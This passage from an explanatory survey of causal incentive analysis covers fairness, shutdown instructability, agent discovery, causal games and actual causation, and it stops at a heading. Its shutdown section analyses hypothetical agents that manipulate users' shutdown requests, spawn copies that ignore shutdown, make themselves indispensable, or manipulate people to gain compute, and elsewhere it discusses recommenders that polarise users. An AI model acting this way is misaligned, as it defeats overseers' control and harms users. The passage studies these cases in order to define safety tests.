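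The probabilities 0.3 and 0.8 don't determine what kind of school a particular applicant would have attended in the other group. Suppose each applicant instead has two separate draws, one for each group. An applicant from group 0 at a poor school would then have had a good one in group 1 with probability 0.8 instead of 5/7, and some applicants at good schools would have lost their places. The overall shift is still 0.5. We can't tell from school records which equation is right, because nobody appears in both groups. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) objects that the definition has no meaning until one chooses which counterfactual worlds to consider and what makes them close to the actual one.

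Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that demographic parity, a much simpler standard, would suffice. It requires only that each group receive favorable predictions at the same rate. Rosenblatt claims that every counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity, and that a trivial change makes any algorithm that satisfies parity counterfactually fair. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes this equivalence.

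The implication holds in the grade predictor because nothing in the diagram affects race. It can fail when there is a common cause. Suppose the region where people live affects both their group and their school, but their group does not affect their school. Changing an applicant's group would then not change a prediction based only on school, so the predictor would be counterfactually fair even though one group received good predictions more often.

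### Whether to hold the school fixed

Carey and colleagues report an objection from Kilbertus and others that counterfactual fairness rules out too many decisions, because an attribute may legitimately affect a decision through a *resolving variable*. The university could say that it is looking for applicants who will do well, that an applicant's school is good evidence of this, and that it treats applicants from similar schools alike. On this view, the school is a resolving variable and should stay fixed, so the relevant shift is zero.

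Silvia Chiappa's *path-specific* counterfactual fairness makes this choice explicit. The analyst labels each path from the attribute to the decision as fair or unfair, and counts only the influence along unfair paths. The grade predictor passes if the analyst labels the path through the school as fair, and fails otherwise.

The argument against holding the school fixed is that past injustice may have determined who attends which school. Kusner and colleagues developed their definition because many past decisions were biased against particular groups, and a predictor that takes the results of those decisions as given may perpetuate the bias. An applicant from group 0 who attends a poor school because of past injustice is still disadvantaged by it, even if the university treats all applicants from poor schools equally badly.

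Carey and colleagues' example of a system that predicts car accidents shows the difficulty more clearly. Race affects where people live, and address affects how many accidents are *recorded*, but not how many happen. Suppose drivers in two districts both have accidents at a rate of 10%, but the authorities record all the accidents in the first district and only half of those in the second. A predictor trained on the records will rate drivers in the first district as twice as risky. Holding address fixed would hide this error entirely, even though address sounds like a reasonable thing for an insurer to consider.

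The diagram shows that school affects actual grades whereas address affects only the records, which is a good reason to distrust the path through address more. It can't settle the dispute, because it can't show whether the university may act on a real difference in grades.

Carey and colleagues also discuss a test that doesn't require labelling paths by hand. It counts an incentive as unfair only if the attribute has both a response incentive and value of information. The grade predictor passes whether or not it observes the school, because race never has both. But the accident predictor passes too, because race adds no useful information once the predictor has the address. In effect, this test holds fixed whatever the predictor observes.

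It can also miss a plain case of discrimination if the analyst relies on calculated values. Suppose the predictor sees no school, only a record that copies race exactly, and so predicts good grades for group 1 and poor grades for group 0. Observing race as well would add nothing, so its value of information is zero, and the predictor passes although it uses nothing but race. (The graphical version would still raise an alarm, because it considers every model that fits the diagram, including those in which the copy is imperfect.)

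### Fixing the instruction

A response incentive on a shutdown button is usually desirable, but it doesn't ensure that the agent will obey the button. An agent that always does the opposite of what it is told also responds to the button. As Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, graphical tests show only whether an agent has an incentive to respond, not whether it will respond appropriately.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines more specific properties for a *shutdown problem*. The agent makes an early decision D₁, a human makes a request H, and the agent makes a later decision D₂. H = 0 is a request to shut down. S records whether the agent and any other agents it has created have shut down, and S = 0 means they have. The diagram contains the path D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U, where U is the *human's* utility and zero is a neutral level.

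| Property | What the analyst changes | What stays fixed | What the property requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience | Sets H to 0 | The policy for both decisions, and all other equations | S = 0 with probability 1 |
| Vigilance | Sets S to 0, and compares the result with what the agent would do | What the human observes, and the policy | H = 0 whenever the human could expect more from shutdown |
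| Caution | Sets S to 0 | The policy, and its effects that don't depend on S | Expected U of at least 0 |
| Non-obstruction | Replaces the equations for H and U | The policy, and all other equations | Expected U at least as high as with S set to 0 |

A policy is *shutdown instructable* if it is obedient, ensures that the human is vigilant with probability 1, and is cautious.

Carey and Everitt's main example is a chatbot that may manipulate its user. Suppose continuing the conversation is worth 1 to half of users and −1 to the others, and shutdown is worth 0. Without manipulation, users ask the chatbot to shut down exactly when continuing would harm them, but manipulation reverses their requests.

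| Policy | Obedient | Ensures vigilance | User's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the user alone, then obey | Yes | Yes | 0.5 |
| Manipulate, then obey | Yes | No | −0.5 |
| Manipulate, then do the opposite | No | Yes | 0.5 |

The obedience test cannot distinguish the first two policies. It sets the user's request, H, from outside, which cuts the arrows into H and removes any influence D₁ had on the request. If the analyst wants to know whether the agent controls its own instructions, this is the error of fixing a variable on the path. The test does detect other ways of avoiding shutdown. For example, if the agent used D₁ to start copies of itself that ignore requests, the copies would still be running after do(H = 0), and S would not be 0.

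Setting the request also differs from observing the requests that users actually make. Carey and Everitt call a policy obedient *on distribution* if the agent always shuts down when a user actually requests it. An agent that persuaded every user never to request shutdown would meet this condition, even if it would ignore such a request. Replacing obedience with this condition gives *weak shutdown instructability*.

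### Vigilance and caution

Vigilance requires the human to ask for shutdown whenever, given what the human observes, the human's expected utility would be higher if the agent shut down than under the agent's policy. The human may also ask in other cases.

The chatbot that manipulates and obeys fails this test because it continues when users harmed by the conversation ask it to. The third chatbot passes indirectly, by shutting down whenever continuing would harm the user, so the user never needs to ask.

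Obedience and vigilance do not prevent an agent from doing harm by making itself indispensable. Suppose an agent takes over a company's accounts so that the company's utility is −3 if it keeps the agent and −5 if it shuts the agent down. A vigilant manager will not ask for shutdown, so the company ends up with −3 even if the agent is obedient. Caution rules this out because it requires the expected utility of shutdown to be at least 0, and here it is −5.

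Together, the three properties guarantee that the human's expected utility is at least 0. If keeping the agent running would be worse than shutdown, given what the human observes, a vigilant human will ask for shutdown and an obedient agent will comply. The policy therefore always does at least as well as shutdown, and caution ensures that shutdown is worth at least 0.

### When the human changes their mind

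Non-obstruction asks whether the human would still be in control if they wanted something else. The analyst keeps the agent's policy and replaces the human's utility function, together with the rule by which the human makes requests. The policy is non-obstructive for a set of such changes if, under each of them, it does at least as well as shutting down. (Carey and Everitt's printed definition says "better than" rather than "at least as well as." An agent that always shut down would then be obstructive, which contradicts their theorem.)

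The chatbot that manipulates users and does the opposite of what they ask gives them an average utility of 0.5, the same as the respectful chatbot. Now suppose users no longer care about the conversation and lose 1 only if the chatbot continues after they ask it to stop. The manipulative chatbot does this to half of them, so their expected utility is −0.5, whereas shutdown would give them 0. The respectful chatbot never ignores a request, so its users lose nothing. Carey and Everitt use a similar case to show that an agent can shut down whenever the human's current values call for it and still be obstructive.

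They prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change that leaves vigilant humans vigilant. The forward direction uses the same argument as the guarantee above. To prove the converse, they take a policy that is disobedient or lets vigilance lapse, and construct a human who suffers badly from that failure.

The theorem covers only changes that preserve vigilance, which is a large restriction. A person who comes to like a chatbot may also stop being vigilant, and the theorem does not protect them in that case. The theorem also does not require caution. The agent in charge of the accounts is non-obstructive under the company's current values because −3 is better than −5.

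### What influence remains allowed

None of these properties rules out manipulation. Carey and Everitt note that a shutdown-instructable agent may still influence a person's mood, preferences, or instructions about matters other than shutdown, if it does enough good to compensate. For example, it might cure cancer but also manipulate people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant human would let it continue because the overall result is positive.

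An agent may manipulate someone into being vigilant. For example, it could frighten its user into asking for shutdown every time and then obey. If shutdown does no harm, this agent passes all three tests.

An earlier account by Soares and colleagues (2015) would exclude more. It requires, among other things, that a *corrigible* agent not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. Carey and Everitt instead define their properties by behaviour and its consequences, so a tester need not know what the agent was trying to do or assume that it maximises a utility function.

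Carey and Everitt's definitions are hard to test. Engineers can check obedience by issuing requests and seeing whether the system stops. To check vigilance or caution, they must know how much the human would gain or lose from shutdown. Carey and Everitt point out that anyone who knew the human's utility function completely could build an agent to maximise it, and would have much less need for instructions. The results also apply only to a particular human. A chatbot that ensures vigilance in a user who reads its answers closely may fail with one who skims them, so engineers would have to repeat the test for different kinds of user.

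## Deciding whether the agent's policy is held fixed

Of the tests so far, those for value of control and value of information let the agent choose a new policy to suit the change, while those for control and response incentives hold its policy fixed. Kenton and colleagues show how to draw this difference in a diagram and how to find out by experiment which parts of a system adapt.

### A mouse on ice

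Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right (D). Because the ground is icy, the mouse's position X matches its choice with probability 0.75, and otherwise it slides the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. The mouse can't see the cheese before choosing. Its utility U is 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

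If the mouse goes right, it succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. The second term covers the times when the mouse slides left and the cheese is there. Going left succeeds with probability 0.30, so the best policy is to go right.

Suppose someone moves the cheese so that it is on the right with probability 0.1. A mouse with a fixed policy keeps going right and succeeds with probability 0.30, while a mouse that adapts goes left and still succeeds with probability 0.70. Moving the cheese therefore either lowers the mouse's probability of success by 0.40 or leaves it unchanged, depending on what the analyst assumes about its policy.

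Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, call the first kind of change a *post-policy* intervention and the second a *pre-policy* intervention. A post-policy intervention comes after the agent settles its policy, or without the agent's knowledge, so the agent can't adapt even if its policy no longer makes sense. A pre-policy intervention comes before the agent settles its policy, and the agent knows about it.

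A mouse can learn about a change only from experience, so Kenton and colleagues imagine putting the mouse on the ice many times and letting it learn from earlier attempts. Moving the cheese for every attempt is a pre-policy intervention, and the analyst measures the result once the mouse has stopped learning. Moving the cheese for a single attempt after the mouse has stopped learning is a post-policy intervention.

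### Drawing the policy as a variable

To show the difference in the diagram, the analyst gives each ordinary variable an extra parent called a *mechanism variable*, which represents the rule that produces the variable's value. Here, M(D) is the mouse's policy, M(X) is the probability that the mouse ends up where it meant to go, and M(U) is the probability that the cheese is on the right.

The ordinary arrows are D → X → U, as before. Each mechanism variable has an arrow to its own variable. M(X) and M(U) also have arrows to M(D), because the mouse would choose a different policy if the ice or the cheese were different.

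A pre-policy intervention changes a mechanism variable, which can change the policy through the arrows between mechanism variables. A post-policy intervention changes an ordinary variable and leaves the policy unchanged, because no arrow runs from an ordinary variable to a mechanism variable.

Causal models usually assume that one rule can change while all the others stay the same. That assumption is reasonable for physical laws, but Kenton and colleagues point out that it fails for an agent's policy, which depends on the rules that determine what its actions achieve.

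### Finding the arrows by experiment

Kenton and colleagues find the arrows by *leave-one-out discovery*. To test for an arrow from W to V, the analyst fixes every other variable by intervention, varies W, and checks whether V's probability distribution changes. This is Woodward's test for a direct cause, applied to rules as well as to ordinary variables.

For example, suppose the analyst fixes the cheese probability at 0.9 and makes the ice so slippery that the mouse goes where it chose only a quarter of the time. Going left now succeeds with probability 0.70, so the mouse switches to going left, and the analyst draws M(X) → M(D). If the analyst had fixed the cheese probability at 0.5, the mouse would have succeeded half the time whatever it did, and the analyst couldn't have detected the arrow from its policy. The analyst therefore has to try several values for the fixed variables. Forcing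 the mouse to adopt a different policy doesn't change the ice, so there is no arrow M(D) → M(X).

These arrows show that the mouse adapts, but they don't show whether it wants the cheese or just likes being on the right. To find out, the analyst cuts a variable's effects on its children by giving each child a new rule that ignores its parents. An arrow from M(W) to M(V) is *terminal* if it meets two conditions:

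- V's rule still responds to changes in W's rule after the analyst has cut W's effects on its children.
- V's rule stops responding once the analyst has cut V's effects on its own children.

The first condition separates what the agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. The second requires that the rule for V adapt because of V's effects.

| Arrow into the mouse's policy | Does the policy respond after W's effects are cut? | Does it respond after D's effects are cut? | Terminal? |
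|---|---|---|---|
| From the ice, M(X) | No: position no longer affects finding the cheese | No | No |
| From the cheese, M(U) | Yes: U has no children to cut | No | Yes |

A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow leads into its mechanism variable, and a utility if a terminal arrow leads out of its mechanism variable. D is therefore a decision, U is a utility, and X is neither. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

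The mouse has to know which links the analyst has cut. If the analyst secretly stopped position from affecting whether the mouse finds the cheese, the mouse would still respond to changes in the ice, and position would look like something it wanted for its own sake. If the analyst secretly stopped the mouse's choice from affecting its position, the mouse would still respond to the cheese, so the second condition would fail and the analyst would find no decision.

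### When the method is guaranteed to work

Kenton and colleagues prove that the method recovers the correct diagram, including which decisions and utilities belong to which agent, under five assumptions:

- If we link each decision to the utilities of the same agent that it affects directly or through other variables (but not through another of that agent's utilities), each connected group is one whole agent with at least one decision and one utility.
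- Whatever the rules are, every agent responds optimally in every decision context.
- An agent that is indifferent between several policies always chooses among them in the same order of preference.
- Only decisions have mechanism variables with terminal arrows leading into them.
- The analyst can make any variable depend on its parents by any deterministic rule.

The method finds every decision because the analyst can make each variable on a path from a decision D to a utility U copy the one before, so that U = D. The agent then chooses D = 1. If the analyst reverses the last rule, so that U = 1 − D, the agent switches to D = 0, so its policy responds to the rule for U. If D has no effects, every policy is equally good and the agent has no reason to switch. The arrow is therefore terminal. A variable that isn't a utility can matter to an agent only through its children, so no policy responds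 to its rule once the analyst cuts its effects on them.

The second assumption is the hardest to satisfy. If training leaves a system short of the optimum, the system might not respond to a change that should affect its behavior, or might respond to one that shouldn't. Under weaker conditions, the method will still find an agent's decisions, but Kenton and colleagues warn that it may also label other variables as decisions.

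The experiments could also require a lot of computation. If a system has one trained policy and ten other rules, each with just two versions to try, testing every combination would take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 training runs. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that leave-one-out discovery isn't always the most efficient method and expect the approach to be most practical in simulations, where experiments take few resources.

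The first assumption excludes some systems that matter for safety. In an *assistance game*, a robot helps a human whose preferences it doesn't know, and both have the same utility. The method incorrectly identifies them as a single agent, because terminal arrows connect both the robot's and the human's decisions to the shared utility.

### Thermostats, trained policies and uninformed agents

Whether a system looks like an agent depends on how much of its history the analyst holds fixed. Suppose a thermostat turns on a heater whenever the room is below 20 degrees, and someone replaces the heater with a cooler. The thermostat will turn on the cooler when the room is cold, making it colder. If we hold the design fixed, the thermostat doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent. But if the designers had known about the cooler, they would have made a thermostat that turned it on when the room was warm.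 The thermostat together with its design process is therefore an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition.

The same applies to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a policy by trying actions and receiving rewards. After training, the policy is frozen and generally won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects. Retraining in the new environment would produce a different policy. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces. An analyst who tested only the finished policy could conclude that the system has no goal, even if training had selected all its behaviour because it earned reward.

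Not everything counts as an agent when the creation process is included. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe wouldn't be any larger if the pipe were wider, because nobody chose it to fit.

The analyst should let the policy adapt through training when asking what purpose a system's behaviour serves, but hold the trained policy fixed when predicting how a deployed system will respond to a sudden change in its environment.

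An agent can also look unresponsive because it doesn't know about a change. If the analyst moves the cheese for a single attempt, the mouse still goes right, which might suggest that it doesn't care where the cheese is. People are easier to test because the analyst can tell them what has changed. The analyst can tell a language model too, but Su's small experiment with incentives described in the prompt suggests that it may not adapt.

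An agent's decision can change without its policy changing. Suppose the mouse can see the cheese, whose location now has its own node. The best policy is to head for the cheese, which succeeds with probability 0.75. Moving the cheese changes which way the mouse goes, but "head for the cheese" remains the best policy wherever the cheese usually is. An analyst who tested the policy only by moving the cheese would miss that it can adapt. Making the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slid the wrong way would reveal this, because the best policy would then be to head away from the cheese.

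The choice of variables matters as well. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a designer's blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer itself, and whether its readings are correct:

| Variables in the diagram | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

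They accept all three descriptions as reasonable. In the second, the rule for the thermometer includes the designer's choices, so the thermometer looks like a decision. The third is riskier for a safety analyst because, if the diagram omits a system's actual goal, something the system pursues only as a means will look like its goal.

### Misdrawn diagrams

Kenton and colleagues use mechanism variables to correct several published or proposed diagrams. One shows the recommender whose reward is predicted clicks. This diagram admits no control incentive on users' later opinions, but as the earlier example showed, the recommender will still polarise everyone if engineers train the click predictor on past records.

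Suppose users' opinions then stopped responding to posts (O = B). In new records, the neutral post would get 0.6 clicks and the polarising one −0.4, so a retrained recommender would switch to the neutral post. Its policy therefore depends on how posts affect opinions, through the path M(O) → M(U) → M(D).

The ordinary diagram is the same whether or not this route exists. An analyst who held the click predictor fixed would see no response and judge the system safe. Kenton and colleagues conclude that graphical tests for incentives are reliable only if no mechanism variable other than an agent's policy adapts to another mechanism variable.

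Another misdrawn diagram shows an actor-critic system but treats only the critic as an agent. Neither the state of the environment nor the reward lies on a path from the critic's scores to the critic's utility, so the system appears to have no control incentive on either. Suppose the first of two actions leads to a state worth 1 and the second to a state worth 0, and engineers then swap the actions' effects. If we hold the critic's scores fixed, the actor keeps choosing the first action and now gets 0. If the critic learns again, it reverses the scores and the actor switches to the second action.

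The actor's policy thus adapts to the environment through the critic's policy, and the discovery method correctly finds two agents. Kenton and colleagues add that a simpler diagram, which merges actor and critic into one agent, is also accurate. It gives the expected control incentives on the state and the reward.

A third correction concerns an agent whose actions a human may override. The agent's policy depends on the *rule* for overriding, but in an earlier paper Langlois and Everitt drew the policy as an ordinary decision, with an arrow into it from the human's modification. That arrow could suggest that the agent sees the modification before it acts.

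Suppose a short route is worth 10 and a long one 6, but the human's rule is to block the short route half the time, leaving an agent that chose it with 0. An agent that doesn't know this rule takes the short route and averages 5. An agent that knows the rule takes the long route and gets 6. An agent that could see in advance whether the short route would be blocked each time would average 8. An analyst who misreads the arrow would therefore expect the wrong behaviour.

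### One agent, several decisions

The incentive tests in the earlier sections mostly assume a single decision. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to apply them to an agent that makes several. One is to treat the whole plan as a single decision, but then the analyst can't tell which decision an incentive belongs to. The other is to *impute* policies for all the decisions except one, which means the analyst specifies a rule for each of those decisions and treats them as chance variables.

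The result then depends on the rules that the analyst fills in. Take again the recommender that serves each user on two days, with the user's opinion carrying over. The table gives expected clicks over both days:

| Policy imputed for day two | Polarising post on day one | Neutral post on day one | Gain from polarising on day one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always polarising | 4 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Always neutral | 5 | 1.2 | 3.8 |
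| The best post given day one's | 5 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

The third row is correct for a recommender that remembers the first post and chooses well. The other rows give the wrong size for the gain, and with other numbers they could also give the wrong direction. If each polarising post lost 2.5 clicks instead of one, the recommender could still gain 2.3 clicks by polarising everyone on day one and showing the neutral post on day two. Imputing "always polarising" would instead make polarising on day one appear to lose 0.1 clicks.

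Before imputing the best later policy, the analyst has to find it, which is straightforward if it doesn't depend on the earlier policy. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch, whose work Hammond and colleagues extend, call one decision's policy *strategically relevant* to another's if changing the first can change which policy is best for the second.

The analyst can check from the arrows alone whether the policy for D₁ is relevant to D₂. The analyst adds a new parent to D₁, then conditions on D₂ and everything the agent observes when choosing D₂. D₁'s policy is relevant if the new parent is still d-connected to at least one utility that D₂ affects.

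If the recommender remembers the first post, conditioning on that post blocks every path from the new parent, so the first day's policy isn't relevant to the second decision. The analyst can solve for the second day's policy first, fill it in, and then solve for the first day's. If the recommender forgets the first post, each policy is relevant to the other, and the analyst has to solve for both together. An agent has *sufficient recall* when there are no such cycles of relevance among its own policies.

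The analyst should also impute a rule, not an action. Benthall and Lujan (2026) discuss a consumer who decides how much to spend in each of two periods. The best rule for the second period is to spend everything that is left. Under this rule, saving in the first period pays for later spending. But suppose the consumer starts with 10 and has no other income, and the analyst fixes second-period spending at 4. Saving then appears useless, and spending all 10 in the first period appears best, even though that leaves nothing to pay for the 4.

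Benthall and Lujan's models can also include how an agent forms its memories, so an analyst can represent the drawbacks of remembering itself. The models cover only one agent, and Benthall and Lujan leave models with several agents to future work.

### Several agents

Hammond and colleagues' *causal games* extend CIDs to several agents, each with its own decisions and utilities. The usual solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is the best available given the others' policies. Mechanism variables are especially useful here because agents' policies may depend on one another even when no ordinary arrow connects their decisions.

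Take two firms that set their prices at the same time, and let c be a cost that only the first firm pays. Their best prices are

p₁ = 1 + c + 0.5p₂ and p₂ = 1 + 0.5p₁.

With c = 0, both firms charge 2. Suppose c rises to 1. If the second firm's price stays fixed at 2, the first firm charges 1 + 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 3. If the second firm adapts, substituting its equation into the first firm's gives p₁ = 2.5 + 0.25p₁, so p₁ is about 3.33 and p₂ about 2.67. An analyst who wrongly held the second firm's policy fixed would underestimate the first firm's price rise by a quarter.

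The analyst must also ask who knows about the rise. *Causality and Strategic Reasoning* (Fox, 2024) makes the same point about supply chains, where the effect of a disruption at one company depends on whether the others find out and adapt. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends the theory to interventions that only some agents can see. It proves that any such case reduces to an ordered list of simple changes, with each agent choosing its policy at some point in the list. Interventions that everyone sees, or that nobody sees, are special cases.

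What each agent believes about the others matters too:

| Who knows about the higher cost | p₁ | p₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 2 | 2 |
| Only the first, which knows that the second doesn't | 3 | 2 |
| Only the first, which thinks that the second knows too | 3.33 | 2 |
| Both, and each knows that the other does | 3.33 | 2.67 |

Mishra and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma shows how much these beliefs can change. Alice and Bob each get one year in prison if both cooperate and two years if both defect. If only one cooperates, that prisoner gets five years and the other goes free. Normally both defect and serve four years in total.

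Suppose someone tells Alice, but not Bob, that both will go free if both cooperate. Mutual cooperation now looks like an equilibrium to her, alongside mutual defection. If she cooperates half the time while Bob still defects, the promised reward makes things worse by raising the expected total to 4.5 years. But this assumes Alice thinks Bob has also heard the news. If she knows he hasn't, she will expect him to defect and will defect too, so the total will stay at four years.

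A game may also have several equilibria, so Hammond and colleagues ask whether a claim holds in every equilibrium, much as the incentive definitions refer to every optimal policy. In an example that both papers use, a firm decides whether to hire a worker. Half of workers are hard-working, but the firm can see only whether the worker went to university. In one equilibrium, hard workers go to university half the time and lazy ones never do, while the firm hires every graduate and four fifths of non-graduates. A hard worker is then hired with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. In other equilibria, that probability is 1.

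If everyone becomes hard-working and both sides know it, the firm hires the worker in every equilibrium. But if the change comes after both sides have settled on the policies just described, the firm hires the worker with probability 0.9, because it still turns away a fifth of applicants without degrees.

Incentive tests for several agents are less developed than causal games. Everitt and colleagues say the single-decision tests can still be used when no other mechanism variable adapts to the change in question. Otherwise, holding the other agents' policies fixed is hard to justify.

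Holding one agent's policy fixed can raise or lower that agent's payoff, depending on who knows about it. Mishra and colleagues describe a game in which one action is better for the first player whatever the second player does, and the first player ends up with a payoff of 2. If the first player visibly commits to the *other* action, the second player's best reply changes and the first player gets 3. If the second player doesn't learn of the commitment, her reply stays the same and the first player gets less than 2.

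The discovery method can miss this kind of influence. Kenton and colleagues describe a game in which the first agent's decision affects the second agent's utility but not its own, while the second agent's decision affects both. The first agent can still affect its own utility through its policy, because the second agent adapts to that policy. But the method's assumptions rule out choosing a policy for that reason, so the method labels the first agent's decision and utility as chance variables.

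## Judging what an agent brought about and what it intended

The tests so far assess how an agent would behave, or what it would gain, across all the settings that a model allows. After an accident or a crime, people want to know whether a particular action caused the outcome and whether the agent intended it. Whether the action caused the outcome on that occasion is a question of *actual causation*. The analyst usually knows how everything turned out, and so can consider holding variables fixed at the values they actually took.

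### A shot with a backup

*Mental Causation by Causal Modelling* uses a well-known example in which an apprentice assassin shoots and kills a victim. An expert was standing by and would have fired if the apprentice had lost his nerve. Let A be 1 if the apprentice fires, E be 1 if the expert fires, and D be 1 if the victim dies, with each variable 0 otherwise. Then E = 1 − A and D = max(A, E). In the actual case, A = 1, E = 0 and D = 1.

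The test that lawyers call "but-for" changes A to 0 and lets everything else respond. The expert then fires and the victim still dies, so by this test the apprentice's shot made no difference. If we also hold E at its actual value of 0, the victim lives, so the death does depend on the apprentice's shot, as *Mental Causation by Causal Modelling* points out.

The rule of fixing variables off the path and leaving those on it free gives this answer only after the analyst has chosen a path. E is off the direct path A → D, by which the apprentice killed the victim, but on the path A → E → D, by which the apprentice's shot saves the victim from the expert. The plain comparison combines these two effects, which cancel.

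Both comparisons are useful. Suppose a second recommender shows a user a polarising post whenever the first one doesn't. The first recommender shows the post and the user becomes polarised. To decide whether the first recommender caused the polarisation, we should hold the second one's inaction fixed. To decide whether switching off the first recommender would have protected the user, we should let the second one respond. It would have shown the post, so the user would still have become polarised.

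### Actual and non-actual values

Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, let the analyst hold variables at values they didn't actually take. They argue for this with an example in which two arsonists each drop a match in a dry forest, and either match alone would burn the forest down. If we hold the second match at its actual value, the forest burns whatever the first arsonist does. If we instead suppose that the second arsonist dropped no match, the fire depends on the first match, so they count each match as a cause.

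This freedom needs a limit. Suppose one man loads a second man's gun, the second man doesn't shoot, and a third man shoots a prisoner dead. Nobody wants to call the loading a cause of the death, even though the death would have depended on it if the second man had fired and the third had not.

Halpern and Pearl therefore also require that, with the supposed cause in place, the outcome still occurs if we make only some of the hypothetical changes or return other variables to their actual values. Loading the gun fails this test because if we change only the third man's action, nobody shoots and the prisoner lives, even though the gun is loaded.

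Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, drops non-actual values altogether. Under his modified definition, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if:

- Both the event and the outcome happened.
- For some set of other variables, possibly empty, holding them at their actual values and changing the event would have prevented the outcome.
- No smaller part of the event meets the second condition by itself.

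The third condition matters when the event combines several things. Neither arsonist's match is now a cause by itself, but the two together are, and Halpern calls each match *part of a cause*.

A case that Halpern takes from Hitchcock separates the definitions more sharply. An assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard puts in an antidote anyway, and the victim survives. Most people would say the antidote did not cause the survival. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, however, we may suppose that the coffee was poisoned. Survival then depends on the antidote, so the antidote is a cause. Under Halpern's definition, the poison has to stay absent, and the victim survives with or without the antidote. The antidote is then only part of a cause, together with the absence of poison.

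This case has the same equations as the arsonists' fire. The victim survives if the coffee contains an antidote or no poison, and both were true, just as the forest burns if either match falls, and both fell. Any definition based on the equations alone must therefore treat the antidote like a match. To tell them apart, Halpern suggests adding a judgement about what is *normal* and discounting comparisons with worlds less normal than the actual one. A world with poison and no antidote may not be as normal as the actual world, so the antidote would not even be part of a cause.

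Halpern also discusses an earlier definition by Hitchcock, from 2001, which requires the analyst to pick a single path and hold every variable outside it at its actual value. Suppose a system sends an alarm by email and by text, and either message would wake an engineer. Without the alarm the engineer would have stayed asleep, so the alarm is a cause. But if we test the path through the email, we have to hold the text fixed as received, and the engineer wakes even without the alarm. Testing the path through the text gives the same result, so the alarm doesn't qualify as a cause under this definition.

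| Event and outcome | Halpern and Pearl | Hitchcock (2001) | Halpern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apprentice's shot, death | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| One arsonist's match, fire | Cause | Not a cause | Part of a cause |
| Antidote in unpoisoned coffee, survival | Cause | Not a cause | Part of a cause |
| Alarm sent two ways, engineer wakes | Cause | Not a cause | Cause |

Allowing non-actual values also makes the verdict depend on which alternatives the model includes. In another of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant in a river, company B dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. If A could only have dumped 100 kilograms or none, B is not a cause under Halpern and Pearl's definition, because B's 60 kilograms don't change whether the fish die in either case. If A could also have dumped 50, B is a cause, even though both companies actually dumped the same amounts as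 before.

Under Halpern's definition, B is not a cause either way. Halpern acknowledges that the law would typically hold B partly responsible, and he thinks a separate measure of blame that accounts for what each company knew might handle this better.

Halpern's definition is also easier to apply once an analyst has a finished model. With ten other yes-or-no variables, the analyst has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to choose which ones to freeze. Under a definition that lets each variable be free, set to 0 or set to 1, the analyst would have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations.

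However, no definition can make up for a missing variable. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. If the model includes only the two throws and the shattering, it has the same equation as the arsonists' fire, so we can't use it to single out Suzy's throw as the cause. Halpern and Pearl therefore add variables for whether each rock *hits* the bottle. Billy's rock didn't hit, so we can hold that fixed, and the shattering then depends on Suzy's throw.

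### Freezing the wrong variable

Holding a variable at its actual value can also make something count as a cause when it isn't one. Suppose an assassin poisons the coffee only because he has seen the bodyguard add the antidote, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. The victim survives, and would also have survived without the antidote, since there would have been no poison. But if we hold the poison as present and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival under all versions of Halpern and Pearl's definition.

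The equations again match those of an earlier case, with the antidote in place of the apprentice's shot, the absence of poison in place of the expert's shot, and survival in place of death. The step that correctly identified the apprentice as the killer also implies that the bodyguard saved a life he had put at risk. Halpern again appeals to normality, since an assassin who poisons coffee that contains no antidote contradicts the story.

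Künnemann, Garg and Backes (2019), in *Causality & Control Flow*, think the trouble comes from freezing the wrong kind of variable. In one of their examples, a couple have agreed to attend a concert but can't remember whether it was Bach or Stravinsky. They both check the same note, which says Bach, and take the train together because they chose the same concert. They would have travelled together whatever the note said. But if we freeze one person's choice at Bach and change the note to Stravinsky, they choose different concerts and don't take the train. The word "Bach" on the note then counts as a cause of their taking the train, which Künnemann and colleagues call spurious.

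They distinguish *control flow*, which steps of a process took place, from *data flow*, the values those steps handle. Whether Billy's rock hit the bottle belongs to control flow, while the choice of Bach belongs to data flow. If the analyst may freeze only control-flow variables, the note is no longer a cause. The case of the assassin who wants to flatter the bodyguard is still a problem, because adding the poison is a step that took place. Künnemann and colleagues therefore propose a stricter definition, under which the comparison can't include any step that didn't occur. Once they add variables for the steps, the antidote is not a cause.

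They checked their definition on 34 examples from the literature and report satisfying answers on all of them, though they had to redraw many of the models to show control flow. They don't claim that every situation has such variables. The distinction could be useful for software agents, whose logs may show which branch of a program ran. It is less clear how to apply it to a user's opinion, which is both a value and a step in how the recommender gets its clicks.

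### From causing to intending

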